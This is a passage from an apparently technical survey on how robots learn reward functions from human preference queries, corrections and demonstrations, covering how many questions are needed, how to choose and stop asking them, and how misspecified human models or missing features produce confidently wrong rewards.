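Knowing the true reward also makes some problems look easier to solve than they are. Tien and colleagues could remove the irrelevant features because they could check which features were in the formula for the true reward. The designer of a coffee arm has no such formula, and the user may not be able to say which features matter to them.

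The simulated people are also simpler than real ones. Bajgar and colleagues generated their demonstrations with a fixed level of noise and, in the main tests, gave their algorithm the correct value. In a separate test with wrong values, assuming too much noise was safer than assuming too little. With few demonstrations, assuming too much noise even worked better than using the true value. A real person's noise level is unknown and probably changes from one question to the next, so a robot that learns from a few answers should lean towards assuming more noise.

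## How many questions theory and simulation call for

The number of answers a robot needs depends on how many possibilities it has to tell apart and how much it learns from each answer. Information theory gives a minimum that no method of choosing questions can beat.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

A robot that receives n error-free yes-or-no answers can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. Nine answers allow 512 and ten allow 1,024, so picking the right one of 1,000 equally likely behaviours takes at least 10. When people make mistakes, each answer carries less than one bit. If an answer is right with probability a, it carries at most

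1 + a × log₂ a + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a) bits

| Chance that an answer is right | Most information per answer (bits) | Answers needed to pick one of 1,000 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.71 | about 14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 19 |
| 73% | 0.16 | about 62 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 343 |

A robot gets this much from an answer only if the question splits the remaining probability evenly and is as easy to answer as the earlier ones. Such questions become harder to find as the remaining reward functions become more alike. In the earlier two-reward example, the candidates were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the person picked the better trajectory with probability 0.73. If the candidates are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the same two trajectories differ in reward by only 0.2, and the person picks the better one with probability 0.55. The answer carries about 0.007 bits, less than a twentieth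 of the earlier amount. Once the robot has a rough estimate, halving the remaining error in the weights therefore tends to take about four times as many answers in total.

### Five ways to choose the next question

Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example considers four reward functions equally likely. Under two of them the person likes gravel, to different degrees, and under the other two they dislike it. Crossing the patch is harmful under one of the two where they dislike gravel, and harmless under the other three functions. Today's trip involves the patch but no gravel. As before, crossing earns 10 if it is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, and the detour earns 6. The robot can ask one question, about gravel or about the patch, and the answer will be correct.

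| Criterion | Gravel question | Patch question | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the candidates ruled out, whatever the answer | 1/2 | 1/4 | gravel |
| Information gained | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | gravel |
| Expected gain in plan value | 2 | 3 | patch |
| Largest regret, summed over both mistakes | never considered | 30 | patch |
| Chance that two remaining candidates favour the same plan | 0.75 | 1 | patch |

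Asking about the patch is enough to choose today's plan, whereas asking about gravel may not be. But a robot that asks only about the patch will have less information about gravel tomorrow.

The 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues, described earlier, chooses questions by **volume removed**. Noisy answers never rule out a reward function completely, so the robot measures how much probability each answer would remove. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the person picks either copy with probability 0.5 under every reward function, so each answer appears to remove half of the probability, the most the criterion can guarantee. Bıyık points out that methods of this kind rely on local optima in the search and can produce such uninformative questions.

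**Information gained.** The robot subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from its own:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given w)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E averages over the posterior. The score is high when the robot cannot predict the answer but the person would be sure of it. A question comparing two copies of the same trajectory scores 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. The earlier question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour also scores close to zero.

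**Expected gain in plan value** is the value of an answer from the earlier discussion of asking and hedging, and it takes the stakes into account. Robots usually compute it for one question at a time, which can make them stop asking too early. Suppose the two-reward robot can follow trajectory A, B or C, and considers the two rewards equally likely. It follows C, which has an expected reward of 1.8. It would still follow C after one answer, so one question alone is worth nothing. But two matching answers would raise the expected reward of A or B to 1.88, so asking twice is worth about 0.05 on average.

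**Largest regret.** As in Wilde and colleagues' method, described earlier, the person compares the best plans for two probable but conflicting reward functions. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, credit this method with finding the best trajectory faster than information gain does. But the robot has to find the best plan for every candidate reward it considers, which may take too long for an arm with many joints.

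**Agreement in behaviour.** Ellis and colleagues' own method lets the designer say which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two reward functions lead to similar behaviour. The robot then picks the question after which two draws from its posterior should agree most. For a question Q with possible answers q, the score is

score(Q) = Σ over q of E[P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

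The averages use the posterior from before the question is asked, so the robot can score every question with one set of samples. If f is the logarithm of the posterior probability, the method reduces to information gain. In the table above, f is 1 if two rewards favour the same plan and 0 otherwise.

### Does the choice of criterion matter in practice?

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain in three simulations where the robot learned a reward in one setting and needed it in another. Their simulated people gave the answer that fitted the true reward about 95% of the time.

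- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a feeding task, the robot learned where to place a spoon from comparisons of one arm's movements, and then needed the reward for a different arm.
- In a language task, the program learned a formula for writing quality from comments on a forum about pets' health, and then applied it to comments on a philosophy forum.

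Their method did better in all three, by up to 85%. They measured success by how well the learned reward predicted answers or, in the second setting, matched the true reward, which is close to what their method maximises. They did not compare their method with the largest-regret method, or test how much reward a robot would lose by planning with the learned reward. In the language task, the version built to predict answers also did better than its rival on the measure its rival was designed for. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because the questions were chosen one at a time. They prove that choosing this way loses at most about 37% of the achievable improvement if f has a certain diminishing-returns property, but they do not show that the measures they tested have it.

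The evidence that information gain beats random questions is also mixed. Choosing questions by information gain was clearly better in Bıyık's simulations, but had no reliable advantage in Chen and colleagues' grid worlds, where the training data contained misleading correlations. Bıyık's result also depended on the test set. Most random trajectories in his simulations were dull, such as a car edging back and forth, so he tested the learned rewards on a deliberately varied set. He warned that a test set full of dull trajectories could make random questions look just as good.

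### When to stop asking

*Asking Easy Questions* (Biyik, Palan and colleagues, 2019) introduced information gain for robots with linear rewards, and a rule for when to stop asking questions. For each question, the designer sets the minimum amount of information the answer must be expected to provide. The robot stops when no question it could ask meets its minimum.

In the two-reward example, the question about A and B is worth 0.16 bits at first. Its value falls to 0.13 bits once one reward function leads by one answer, 0.07 with a lead of two, and 0.03 with a lead of three. If the robot asks only while a question is worth more than 0.05 bits, it stops as soon as one reward leads by three. This takes about six questions on average and leaves a 5% chance of favouring the wrong reward. A robot that always asked seven questions would favour the wrong reward 9% of the time, because it would keep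 asking when the early answers agreed and stop too soon when they conflicted.

Someone must still decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. The rule also counts information that has no effect on the plan, so it allows the gravel question even if the robot will never encounter gravel. A threshold on the expected gain in plan value avoids this, because the designer can express the burden of a question in units of reward.

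### Fifty unknown rewards and fewer than a hundred questions

Regan and Boutilier counted questions in small planning problems with ten states and five actions. Each of the 50 state-action pairs had its own reward, and the robot initially had only an upper and a lower bound for it. The robot asked questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", with b halfway between the two bounds, so each answer halved the interval. The simulated user always answered correctly.

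People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Their method does not deal with the confusion of means and ends described earlier.

The experiments compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picked the reward with the widest interval of possible values. The second multiplied each interval's width by how often the robot would take the rewarded action in the relevant state, under either its current plan or the rival plan that would cause it the most regret, and picked the reward with the largest product. The robot planned by minimax regret and, using the second method, found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, on average over 20 random problems. It needed more questions, but fewer than 100, to bring its largest possible regret to zero and so prove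 that its policy was optimal.

Fewer than 50 questions cannot halve all 50 intervals. After the last question, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% when the robot always asked about the widest interval. The robot never asked about most of the rewards, but asked up to eight questions about a few that mattered a great deal. Perhaps surprisingly, these questions also gave a better guaranteed reward than questions chosen for a maximin planner, except at the very beginning.

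The second problem was to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 900 combinations of state and action, but regret fell almost to zero after about 200 questions. The robot asked about only 12% of the combinations, whereas a maximin planner that chose questions the same way asked about 68%. The problem's structure helped, since each server's benefit could only increase with more resources.

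These counts depend heavily on the assumption that every answer is correct. Someone who is right 73% of the time conveys about a sixth as much information per answer, so 100 questions would become at least 600. Real people would probably also make more mistakes as b came closer to the true reward.

### Questions in the middle of a task

A robot that asks all its questions in advance has to prepare for situations that may never come up. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let the robot ask while it works. It first learns how to act under many possible reward functions. During the task it can stop and ask which of two actions the person would prefer next. It asks only if the answer should improve its plan by more than a threshold c:

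value of a question = Σ over answers q of P(q) × max over a of E[Q(a) | q] − max over a of E[Q(a)]

Here Q(a) is the total reward the robot would earn by taking action a now and acting well afterwards. (The paper prints the formula with the maximum inside the average over reward functions. In that form the terms cancel and every question has a value of zero, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

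In grid worlds of up to 15 by 15 tiles, the robot had to reach a goal that only the simulated expert knew. With c below about 0.0012, its average score rose above 0.5 and it asked between 5 and 10 questions per run. This is close to the counting argument's estimate, since picking one of 64 tiles takes 6 bits and picking one of 225 takes 7.8. The robot can manage with slightly fewer questions because it doesn't need to know the exact goal until it is nearby.

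Here, a robot that asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action did worse than one that asked at random times. Myers and colleagues explain that the goal was reachable from everywhere, so the values differed little between possible goals and were a poor guide to when a decision mattered. The first robot also always behaved the same way in the same state, so it could get stuck where it needed an answer but never asked.

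Myers and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulation and on a task where an arm pushes a block to an unknown spot. In both, it scored higher than the two alternatives and asked fewer questions. The number of questions is partly the designer's decision, because they adjusted c until the robot asked about as many as they wanted. The calculation also looks only one question ahead, which makes questions seem less useful than they are. It assumes that the robot will know the true reward for the rest of the task, which makes the robot too confident about its plan. They argue that the two errors may partly cancel.

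Few questions were needed because most of the learning happened beforehand. For driving, the robot started with policies for 100 different sets of preferences, and the answers only had to identify which of them suited the person. The method also needs someone who can answer at once and judge single actions, which is easier when choosing between changing lanes and slowing down than between two small arm movements.

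### Rewards that are not linear

Bıyık's Gaussian-process method does not require a formula for the reward. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and it estimates each trajectory's reward from comparisons involving similar ones. This helps when the best value of a feature lies in the middle of its range. For example, a reward that is linear in shot strength cannot rank a mini-golf robot's medium shot above both a soft one and a hard one.

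He tested the method on a simulated car with four reward features and a simulated robot with two, which hits a falling capsule towards a basket. Simulated users answered up to 200 questions, and he judged each model by how well it predicted their answers to new ones. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted better than a linear model, whose results varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Each result is an average over only five true reward functions.

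A quadratic reward in four features has 14 coefficients, compared with four for a linear one, so it takes more questions to learn. The number of extra questions grows quickly as features are added, because nearby comparisons become rarer. Bıyık assumes few features and lists handling more of them as a limitation.

### Neural networks that learn or repair a reward

Neural networks can learn from raw measurements instead of hand-picked features, but they usually need far more answers. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the robot still failed often after tens of thousands of comparisons.

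One way to reduce the number is to start from a reward that someone has already written. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and train a network to add a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + learned correction

In each round, a learning algorithm finds behaviour that scores well under the current reward, and the person compares it with the behaviour of a reference policy, which may be simple. The questions therefore focus on behaviour that the planner produces, where an error does the most damage. The training also favours small corrections, keeping them close to zero where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, training tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour instead of raising that of the preferred one, because written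 rewards are more often too high than too low.

They tried this on four simulated problems: setting pandemic restrictions, choosing insulin doses, controlling motorway traffic and watering a grid of tomatoes. After two rounds of corrections, the repaired rewards led to much better behaviour than every alternative in three problems, and matched the best alternative in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch with the same kind of comparisons. The results are averages over three runs.

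Even so, the number of comparisons was well beyond a handful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated answers because collecting so many from human experts would have cost too much. In three of the four problems, the correction network had more than a million weights. The repair also did not always last. In the insulin problem, a policy trained for longer on the repaired reward eventually behaved worse.

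They also prove a guarantee for a version of the method with linear rewards. Total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features times √T, so halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds, as in the counting example with nearly equal rewards. The formula cannot be used to calculate how many questions are needed, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward gap the model allows. That factor is about 22 for a gap of 3 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. The guarantee does not cover the version used in the experiments.

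### Seeking uncertainty while learning, avoiding it while acting

The cautious planners described earlier avoid plans whose reward is uncertain. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, built a planner that seeks them out. It trains several networks to predict each of three things: the reward, how the world responds to an action, and the long-term value of a state. Where the predictions disagree, the planner treats them as uncertain and adds a bonus to the plan's score:

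score = expected reward + λ × uncertainty

Each of the three predictions has its own λ, which the program adjusts during training. The method chooses its comparison questions similarly, favouring pairs that have a high predicted reward and that the reward networks disagree about.

The sign of λ should depend on whether the robot can still use what it learns. Suppose the delivery robot gives the patch a 20% chance of being harmful. Crossing then has an expected reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, while the detour has a certain reward of 6. With a bonus of half a standard deviation, crossing scores 10 and the robot tries it. This can be worth the risk if the robot learns from the person's reaction what it needs for many later trips. A robot that will get no more answers gains nothing from the experiment. At a 10% chance of harm, crossing has an expected reward of 7, more than the detour's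 6, and a standard deviation of 9. A penalty of half a standard deviation lowers its score to 2.5, so the robot takes the detour.

A bonus is therefore suitable in a simulator, or where a mistake does little lasting damage. The coffee arm can more safely show the person an animation of an uncertain path than carry a real cup along it. UBP2's questions are about behaviour the robot has already carried out, so it would need some other protection around people.

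UBP2 stops using the bonus when its budget of questions runs out. The robot then follows a policy trained on the expected reward, with no penalty for the remaining uncertainty. Nabail and colleagues cite other work that does subtract a penalty for uncertainty, to keep a robot close to situations covered by its data.

The UBP2 experiments used ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, with answers generated from the true reward. The figures below are success rates averaged over all of training, so they reflect both learning speed and final performance.

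| Version | Average success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain long-term value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain response of the world | 69.8% |
| Questions chosen without optimism | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

Two earlier methods that do not plan with a model of the world reached 60.8% and 61.6%. Removing the reward bonus from planning made almost no difference, while changing how the robot chose its questions lowered the result by nearly seven points. Uncertainty about the objective therefore seems to have helped mainly in choosing questions. Each reduced version had five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The comparison measures how quickly the robot learned with a given number of answers, and smaller numbers of answers were tested on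 only two tasks.

### What drives the number of questions

The reported counts range from five to tens of thousands, but they refer to very different achievements.

| Task | What the robot had to learn | Type of question | Number of questions | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random planning problems (Regan and Boutilier) | 50 rewards | is this reward at least b? (no errors) | fewer than 50 | near-optimal policy |
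| The same problems | 50 rewards | the same | fewer than 100 | provably optimal policy |
| Dividing computing resources (Regan and Boutilier) | 900 rewards | the same | about 200 | regret close to zero |
| Grid worlds (Myers and colleagues) | position of the goal | which of two actions? | 5–10 per run | average score above 0.5 |
| Car and capsule (Bıyık) | a smooth function of two or four features | which of two trajectories? | up to 200 | predicting new answers |
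| Feeding (Tien and colleagues) | a neural network | which of two trajectories? (no errors) | 52,326 | 60% of attempts succeed |

None of these rows describes a robot like the coffee arm, which has a linear reward with four features. The counting argument gives a minimum for this case. Suppose the robot starts with no idea of the direction of the weights and wants an alignment of 0.98. With four features, about 1/590 of all directions are that close to any one estimate. The robot therefore has to choose among at least 590 possible estimates, which takes at least 9.2 bits.

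| Features | Minimum, error-free answers | Minimum, answers right 95% of the time | Minimum, answers right 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 58 |
| 8 | 20 | 27 | 119 |
| 15 | 36 | 50 | 224 |

Noise in the person's answers matters as much as the number of features. With four features, a robot that asks 15 questions has a realistic chance of reaching an alignment of 0.98 only if the person finds nearly all the questions easy. Asking the person to compare clearly different trajectories helps, but the differences left to settle get smaller as the robot learns.

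Prior knowledge reduces the number of questions needed. If the designer already knows whether each of the four features is good or bad, only one sixteenth of the directions remain. This saves four bits, or about 25 answers from someone who is right 73% of the time. A demonstration, a written reward or a library of earlier users can save more if it is roughly correct for this person.

Aiming for a good plan instead of accurate weights may reduce the number of questions the most. If only 20 of the coffee arm's paths could be best under some choice of weights, identifying the best one takes 4.3 bits of information. That requires at least 5 answers if all are correct, or about 27 if each has a 73% chance of being correct. Adding features doesn't change this minimum unless it also adds paths that could be best. But the minimum applies to only one arrangement of the desk, and moving the laptop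 may call for more questions.

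## Errors that more answers do not remove

The minimum numbers of questions above are based on the assumptions that one of the robot's candidate reward functions is right and that the person answers as the choice model predicts. If either assumption is false, more answers can make the robot more confident in a wrong reward.

### How a posterior becomes confident and wrong

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so if one predicts the answers slightly better than the rest, its probability approaches 1 as answers accumulate, even if it is false.

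Suppose the coffee arm's only feature is the cup's height above the table. A woman sitting beside it cares only about how far the cup stays from her, and she pushes it away whenever it comes too close. Because of how the arm bends, 70% of her pushes also raise the cup and 30% lower it. The robot considers two possible objectives, that she wants the cup high or that she wants it low. It treats each push as a choice of the new path over the old one, and its choice model assigns a probability of 0.73 to a push in the direction she wants.

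As with the answers in the two-reward example, an upward and a downward push cancel out, so ten pushes, seven of them upward, count the same as four upward pushes. The odds in favour of "high" are then 55 to 1. After 20 pushes in the same proportion, they are about 3,000 to 1. The wrong candidate fits the data well, since it predicts 73% upward pushes and the robot sees 70%. The arm now carries the cup high, perhaps past her face.

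Adding a third candidate, "height does not matter to her", does not correct the robot's error, even though this candidate is true. It predicts that half the pushes go up, but more than half do, so "high" leads it by 5 to 1 after 20 pushes and by about 120 to 1 after 60. The third candidate would help if her pushes had no tendency to go up or down. In that case, a robot with only "high" and "low" would still become confident in one of them, though both are wrong, because the pushes rarely cancel exactly. After 100 pushes, one direction typically leads by about ten, which gives odds of 22,000 to 1.

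The robot needs the candidate "she wants the cup away from her". If the choice model gives each of her pushes a probability of 0.95 under this reward, the reward leads "high" by about 280 to 1 after the same ten pushes. Even if the robot had initially given this reward a probability of only 1%, it would now lead by almost 6 to 1.

### Checking whether any known objective fits

Bobu and colleagues built a robot that estimates how well its best candidate set of weights explains what the person does, first for physical corrections (2018) and then for demonstrations (2020). Most methods fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but this robot infers β together with the weights. The inferred β is high for weights that make the person's input look like a good choice, and low for all weights if none do. At β = 0 every candidate predicts the same behaviour, so the input leaves the posterior over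 weights unchanged. All the weight vectors must have the same length, because doubling the weights and halving β gives identical predictions.

To test this with demonstrations, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's objective had three features: motion efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 sets of weights for these features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

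| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | the right weights with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | no | a low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | no | from some demonstrations, laptop avoidance with a high β |
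| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | no clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

The first two cases went as intended. In the third, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, so the robot confidently but wrongly inferred that the person was avoiding the laptop, much as the coffee arm did with height. Other people ignored the laptop as they moved the cup past their bodies, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 together, the robot was less confident than it was for real laptop avoidance, but it still slightly favoured the laptop weights.

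The last case shows the opposite weakness, that β can be low even when no feature is missing. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path lowers the cup at once and then keeps it just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks natural but scores badly. A low β may therefore mean that the robot has the right feature in the wrong form or the wrong model of how people move, and the method cannot tell either of these from a missing feature.

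Corrections need a faster calculation, because the arm is moving. The robot compares the person's push, u, with u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ measures how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the woman pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 1 upward, and height is the only feature the robot has. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 upward, so the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes is 17 − 1 = 16. If she had instead pushed 1 upward and 0.25 sideways, the difference would have been 0.0625 and the estimated β would have been 256 times as high. The sideways effort suggests that she wanted something the robot has no feature for.

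From earlier pushes by people whose intentions they knew, Bobu and colleagues worked out how likely a push with a given β is to concern a known feature. The robot uses this to calculate p, the probability that its features explain the push, and scales its learning accordingly. In terms of rewards, the update is

new weights = old weights + α × p × (features after the push − features before)

where α sets the speed of learning. The usual method always takes p to be 1.

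The researchers compared the two methods in a study with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. In two of the four tasks, the robot arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Each participant first saw the path they were supposed to teach, so the researchers could measure how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the target.

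When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the target (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but no reliable difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense because the method reduced wrong learning without supplying the missing feature, so a robot with no feature for a cup's angle would still hold the cup at the wrong angle.

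The check is probably weaker for preference queries. A push has a direction and a strength, so the robot can detect effort that it cannot account for, whereas an answer only indicates which of two options the person prefers. If the woman chose the higher path 70% of the time, a robot free to adjust β would set it to 0.85 and match that rate exactly. To expose the missing feature, the robot could show her two paths that look different but match on every feature it knows. Its model would then give each path a 50% chance, so she would have only a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same path five times in a row.

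### A learner that gets worse as preferences accumulate

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, measured what happens when such a robot asks more questions. They simulated 500 people with random weights on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference queries. One of the learning methods they tested, from Bıyık and colleagues, uses a linear reward and chooses informative questions.

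The linear learner did better with all three features than a neural network that had none of them. When any one feature was removed, the linear learner's average regret rose as the preferences came in, and by the end the neural network had significantly lower regret. Mehta and Losey explain that the robot treated answers about the missing feature as answers about the two it still had. So the person's ten answers were useful, but the linear learner could not use them correctly without the missing feature.

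The network's advantage may depend on how it learned. Mehta and Losey created many smooth random deformations of each demonstration and assumed that the person preferred the original to each of them. They trained three networks on these comparisons and averaged their rewards. This extracts far more information from one demonstration than a single comparison would provide, but it relies on the demonstration being better than its deformed versions.

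### Small errors in the model of the person

A robot can have every feature that matters and still learn the wrong weights if it misunderstands how the person makes choices. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the robot's model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They studied robots that learn from demonstrations and keep only the most likely reward. They measured the error in the model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the robot assumes, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

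Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of demonstrations. In every such case, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, but for whom the reward error is more than half the largest possible. The error does not depend on unlucky data, because the demonstrated actions are the ones this person is most likely to take.

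The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the actions that appear in the data. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1. A low value of the reward parameter θ favours low numbers, and a high value favours high ones. If θ is below 0.001, the person also has an odd habit that makes the probability density a billion times higher in a tiny window around one particular number. If that number is 0.9 and the window is a trillionth wide, the habit accounts for less than a thousandth of the person's choices, and the divergence from the robot's model is only about 0.01. When the robot sees the person choose 0.9, it infers that θ is near 1, but someone who knew about the habit would see overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

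Real people are unlikely to have habits that fit the robot's data so exactly. The second result therefore assumes that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward. More precisely, its logarithm must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c that measures the curvature. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues show that even some simple navigation problems break this rule. Where it holds for both the real and the assumed behaviour,

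expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits under the true reward. The bound limits the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, so the distance it allows shrinks more slowly than the divergence. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a distance of about 0.2, and halving that distance requires a divergence of 0.005, a quarter as large. The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so collecting more does not lower it.

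Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these are very loose. If the person misjudges how actions change the world, the limit is the size of that mistake times a multiplier. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000, so even a tiny misjudgement gives a limit too high to be useful in practice.

In experiments, small divergences between the assumed model and the person's behaviour went with small reward errors, consistent with the second theorem. This held in three grid worlds and in a spacecraft-landing game where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. In the grid worlds, a simulated person either underestimated how often moves went astray or cared too little about later rewards. The researchers calculated that person's average behaviour exactly instead of sampling it, so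 the wrong model caused all of the reward error, as it would with unlimited data.

The researchers also collected landings from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these landings, then moved the robot's assumed model of people step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The reward error fell along the way, and small errors in the model did not appear to produce a terrible reward. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model directly towards the right answer. A designer trying to improve a model of people does not know that direction, and usually has to infer more than one number.

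### Systematic mistakes are different from noise

Treating a person's mistakes as noise can do harm if the mistakes follow a pattern. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, overconfidence about control, and a stronger response to losses than to gains. They found that a robot that assumed these people were noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

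That happens because being confident in a wrong reward is worse than being unsure which reward is right. Some of their tests had 64 candidate rewards. A robot that considers them equally likely gives the true one a probability of 1/64, which is a loss of 6 bits on their measure. A robot that puts 99% on a wrong candidate and spreads the rest evenly over the other 63 has a loss of 12.6 bits.

Irrational people were often easier to learn from than rational ones if the robot knew their pattern of irrationality. In 20 small random tasks, every pattern except the one based on gains and losses had some strength at which the robot inferred the reward better than from a perfectly rational person. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so their driving doesn't reveal that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake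 if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't.

In practice, a designer will not know a person's exact bias. Chan and colleagues report that knowing the type of bias was enough to beat the noisily rational model, even when the robot misjudged the bias's strength. But all of this evidence comes from simulated people with one bias each, and real people have several.

### Options the person did not have

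The choice model compares what the person did with everything they could have done, so it goes wrong if the robot has the wrong list of options. Mehta and Losey mention someone who teaches an arm to move an object across a table but cannot reach the far side, so every demonstration stops partway.

Suppose the person can stop only at the near edge or in the middle, but the robot wrongly believes they could also have reached the far edge. One candidate reward gives 0, 2 and 4 for the near edge, middle and far edge, and the other gives 0, 2 and 0.

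| Options the robot assumes | Chance of stopping in the middle, if far is best | Chance of stopping in the middle, if middle is best |
|---|---|---|
| near, middle | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| near, middle, far | 0.12 | 0.79 |

With the correct list, a stop in the middle gives no evidence about which reward is true. With the longer list, each such stop multiplies the odds in favour of "middle is best" by 6.7, so after three stops the robot believes it at odds of 300 to 1. The reverse mistake does less damage here. If the person could reach the far edge but the robot thought they could not, the robot would miss the evidence in a stop in the middle, but it would not be misled.

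Preference queries largely avoid this problem because the robot chooses both options itself. Mehta and Losey suggest using these queries to correct demonstrations, since someone who cannot reach across a table can still say which of two paths across it they prefer.

### When the person expects the robot to do something else

People also teach according to what they expect the robot to do, and they may be wrong about that. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot writes its instructions without mentioning the patch of ground. The robot gives the patch a 20% chance of being harmful, so a planner that maximises expected reward takes the detour. The robot then takes the owner's silence into account, assuming that an owner who minded wheels on the patch would have mentioned it nine times out of ten and that one who didn't mind would never have mentioned it. The chance of harm falls to 0.2 × 0.1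 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%, and the robot crosses the patch.

But perhaps the owner believed that a fence kept the robot off the patch. They would then have said nothing in either case, and the chance of harm should have stayed at 20%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design can go wrong in the same way if the designer misjudged how the robot would behave in training. Further instructions written under the same false belief will not help. Showing the owner the planned route probably would, because it would reveal the gap in the fence.

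### What persistent errors cost in the long run

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result that bounds the performance lost when answers differ from an ideal judge's. It considers a robot that carries out K trajectories one after another. After each one, M sources, such as different people, compare it with a trajectory from a fixed reference policy. Their answers may differ systematically from the ideal judge's.

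ω limits the total error of each source. A source's error on one trajectory is the absolute difference between the probability that the source prefers it and the probability that the ideal judge would. Over all K trajectories, these errors add up to at most ω. If a source is off by 0.1 every time, ω must be at least 0.1 × K. If it is off by 0.1 on the first 20 comparisons and perfect afterwards, ω can stay at 2 however long the robot works.

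Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm has a total regret of at most

√(K/M) + ω

They also prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case regret lower than the larger of these two terms. More answers and more sources reduce the first term relative to the number of trajectories, but neither removes the second. A learner that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can have much higher regret, equal to the smaller of ω√K and K.

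| Error in each answer's probability, over 10,000 trajectories | Sources | √(K/M) | ω | Possible regret if the learner ignores the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If each answer has an error of 0.01, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term by 90% but does not change ω. When the error is constant, ω grows in proportion to K, so the guaranteed bound on average regret per trajectory does not fall to zero.

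These are worst cases, and because the formula leaves out constants, it cannot be applied to a robot with ten answers. A large ω is also not always harmful, because an error matters only if it changes which plan looks best. If someone is merely less consistent than the ideal judge, all their probabilities are off and ω is large, but they still prefer the same trajectories on the whole.

### Which remedies help

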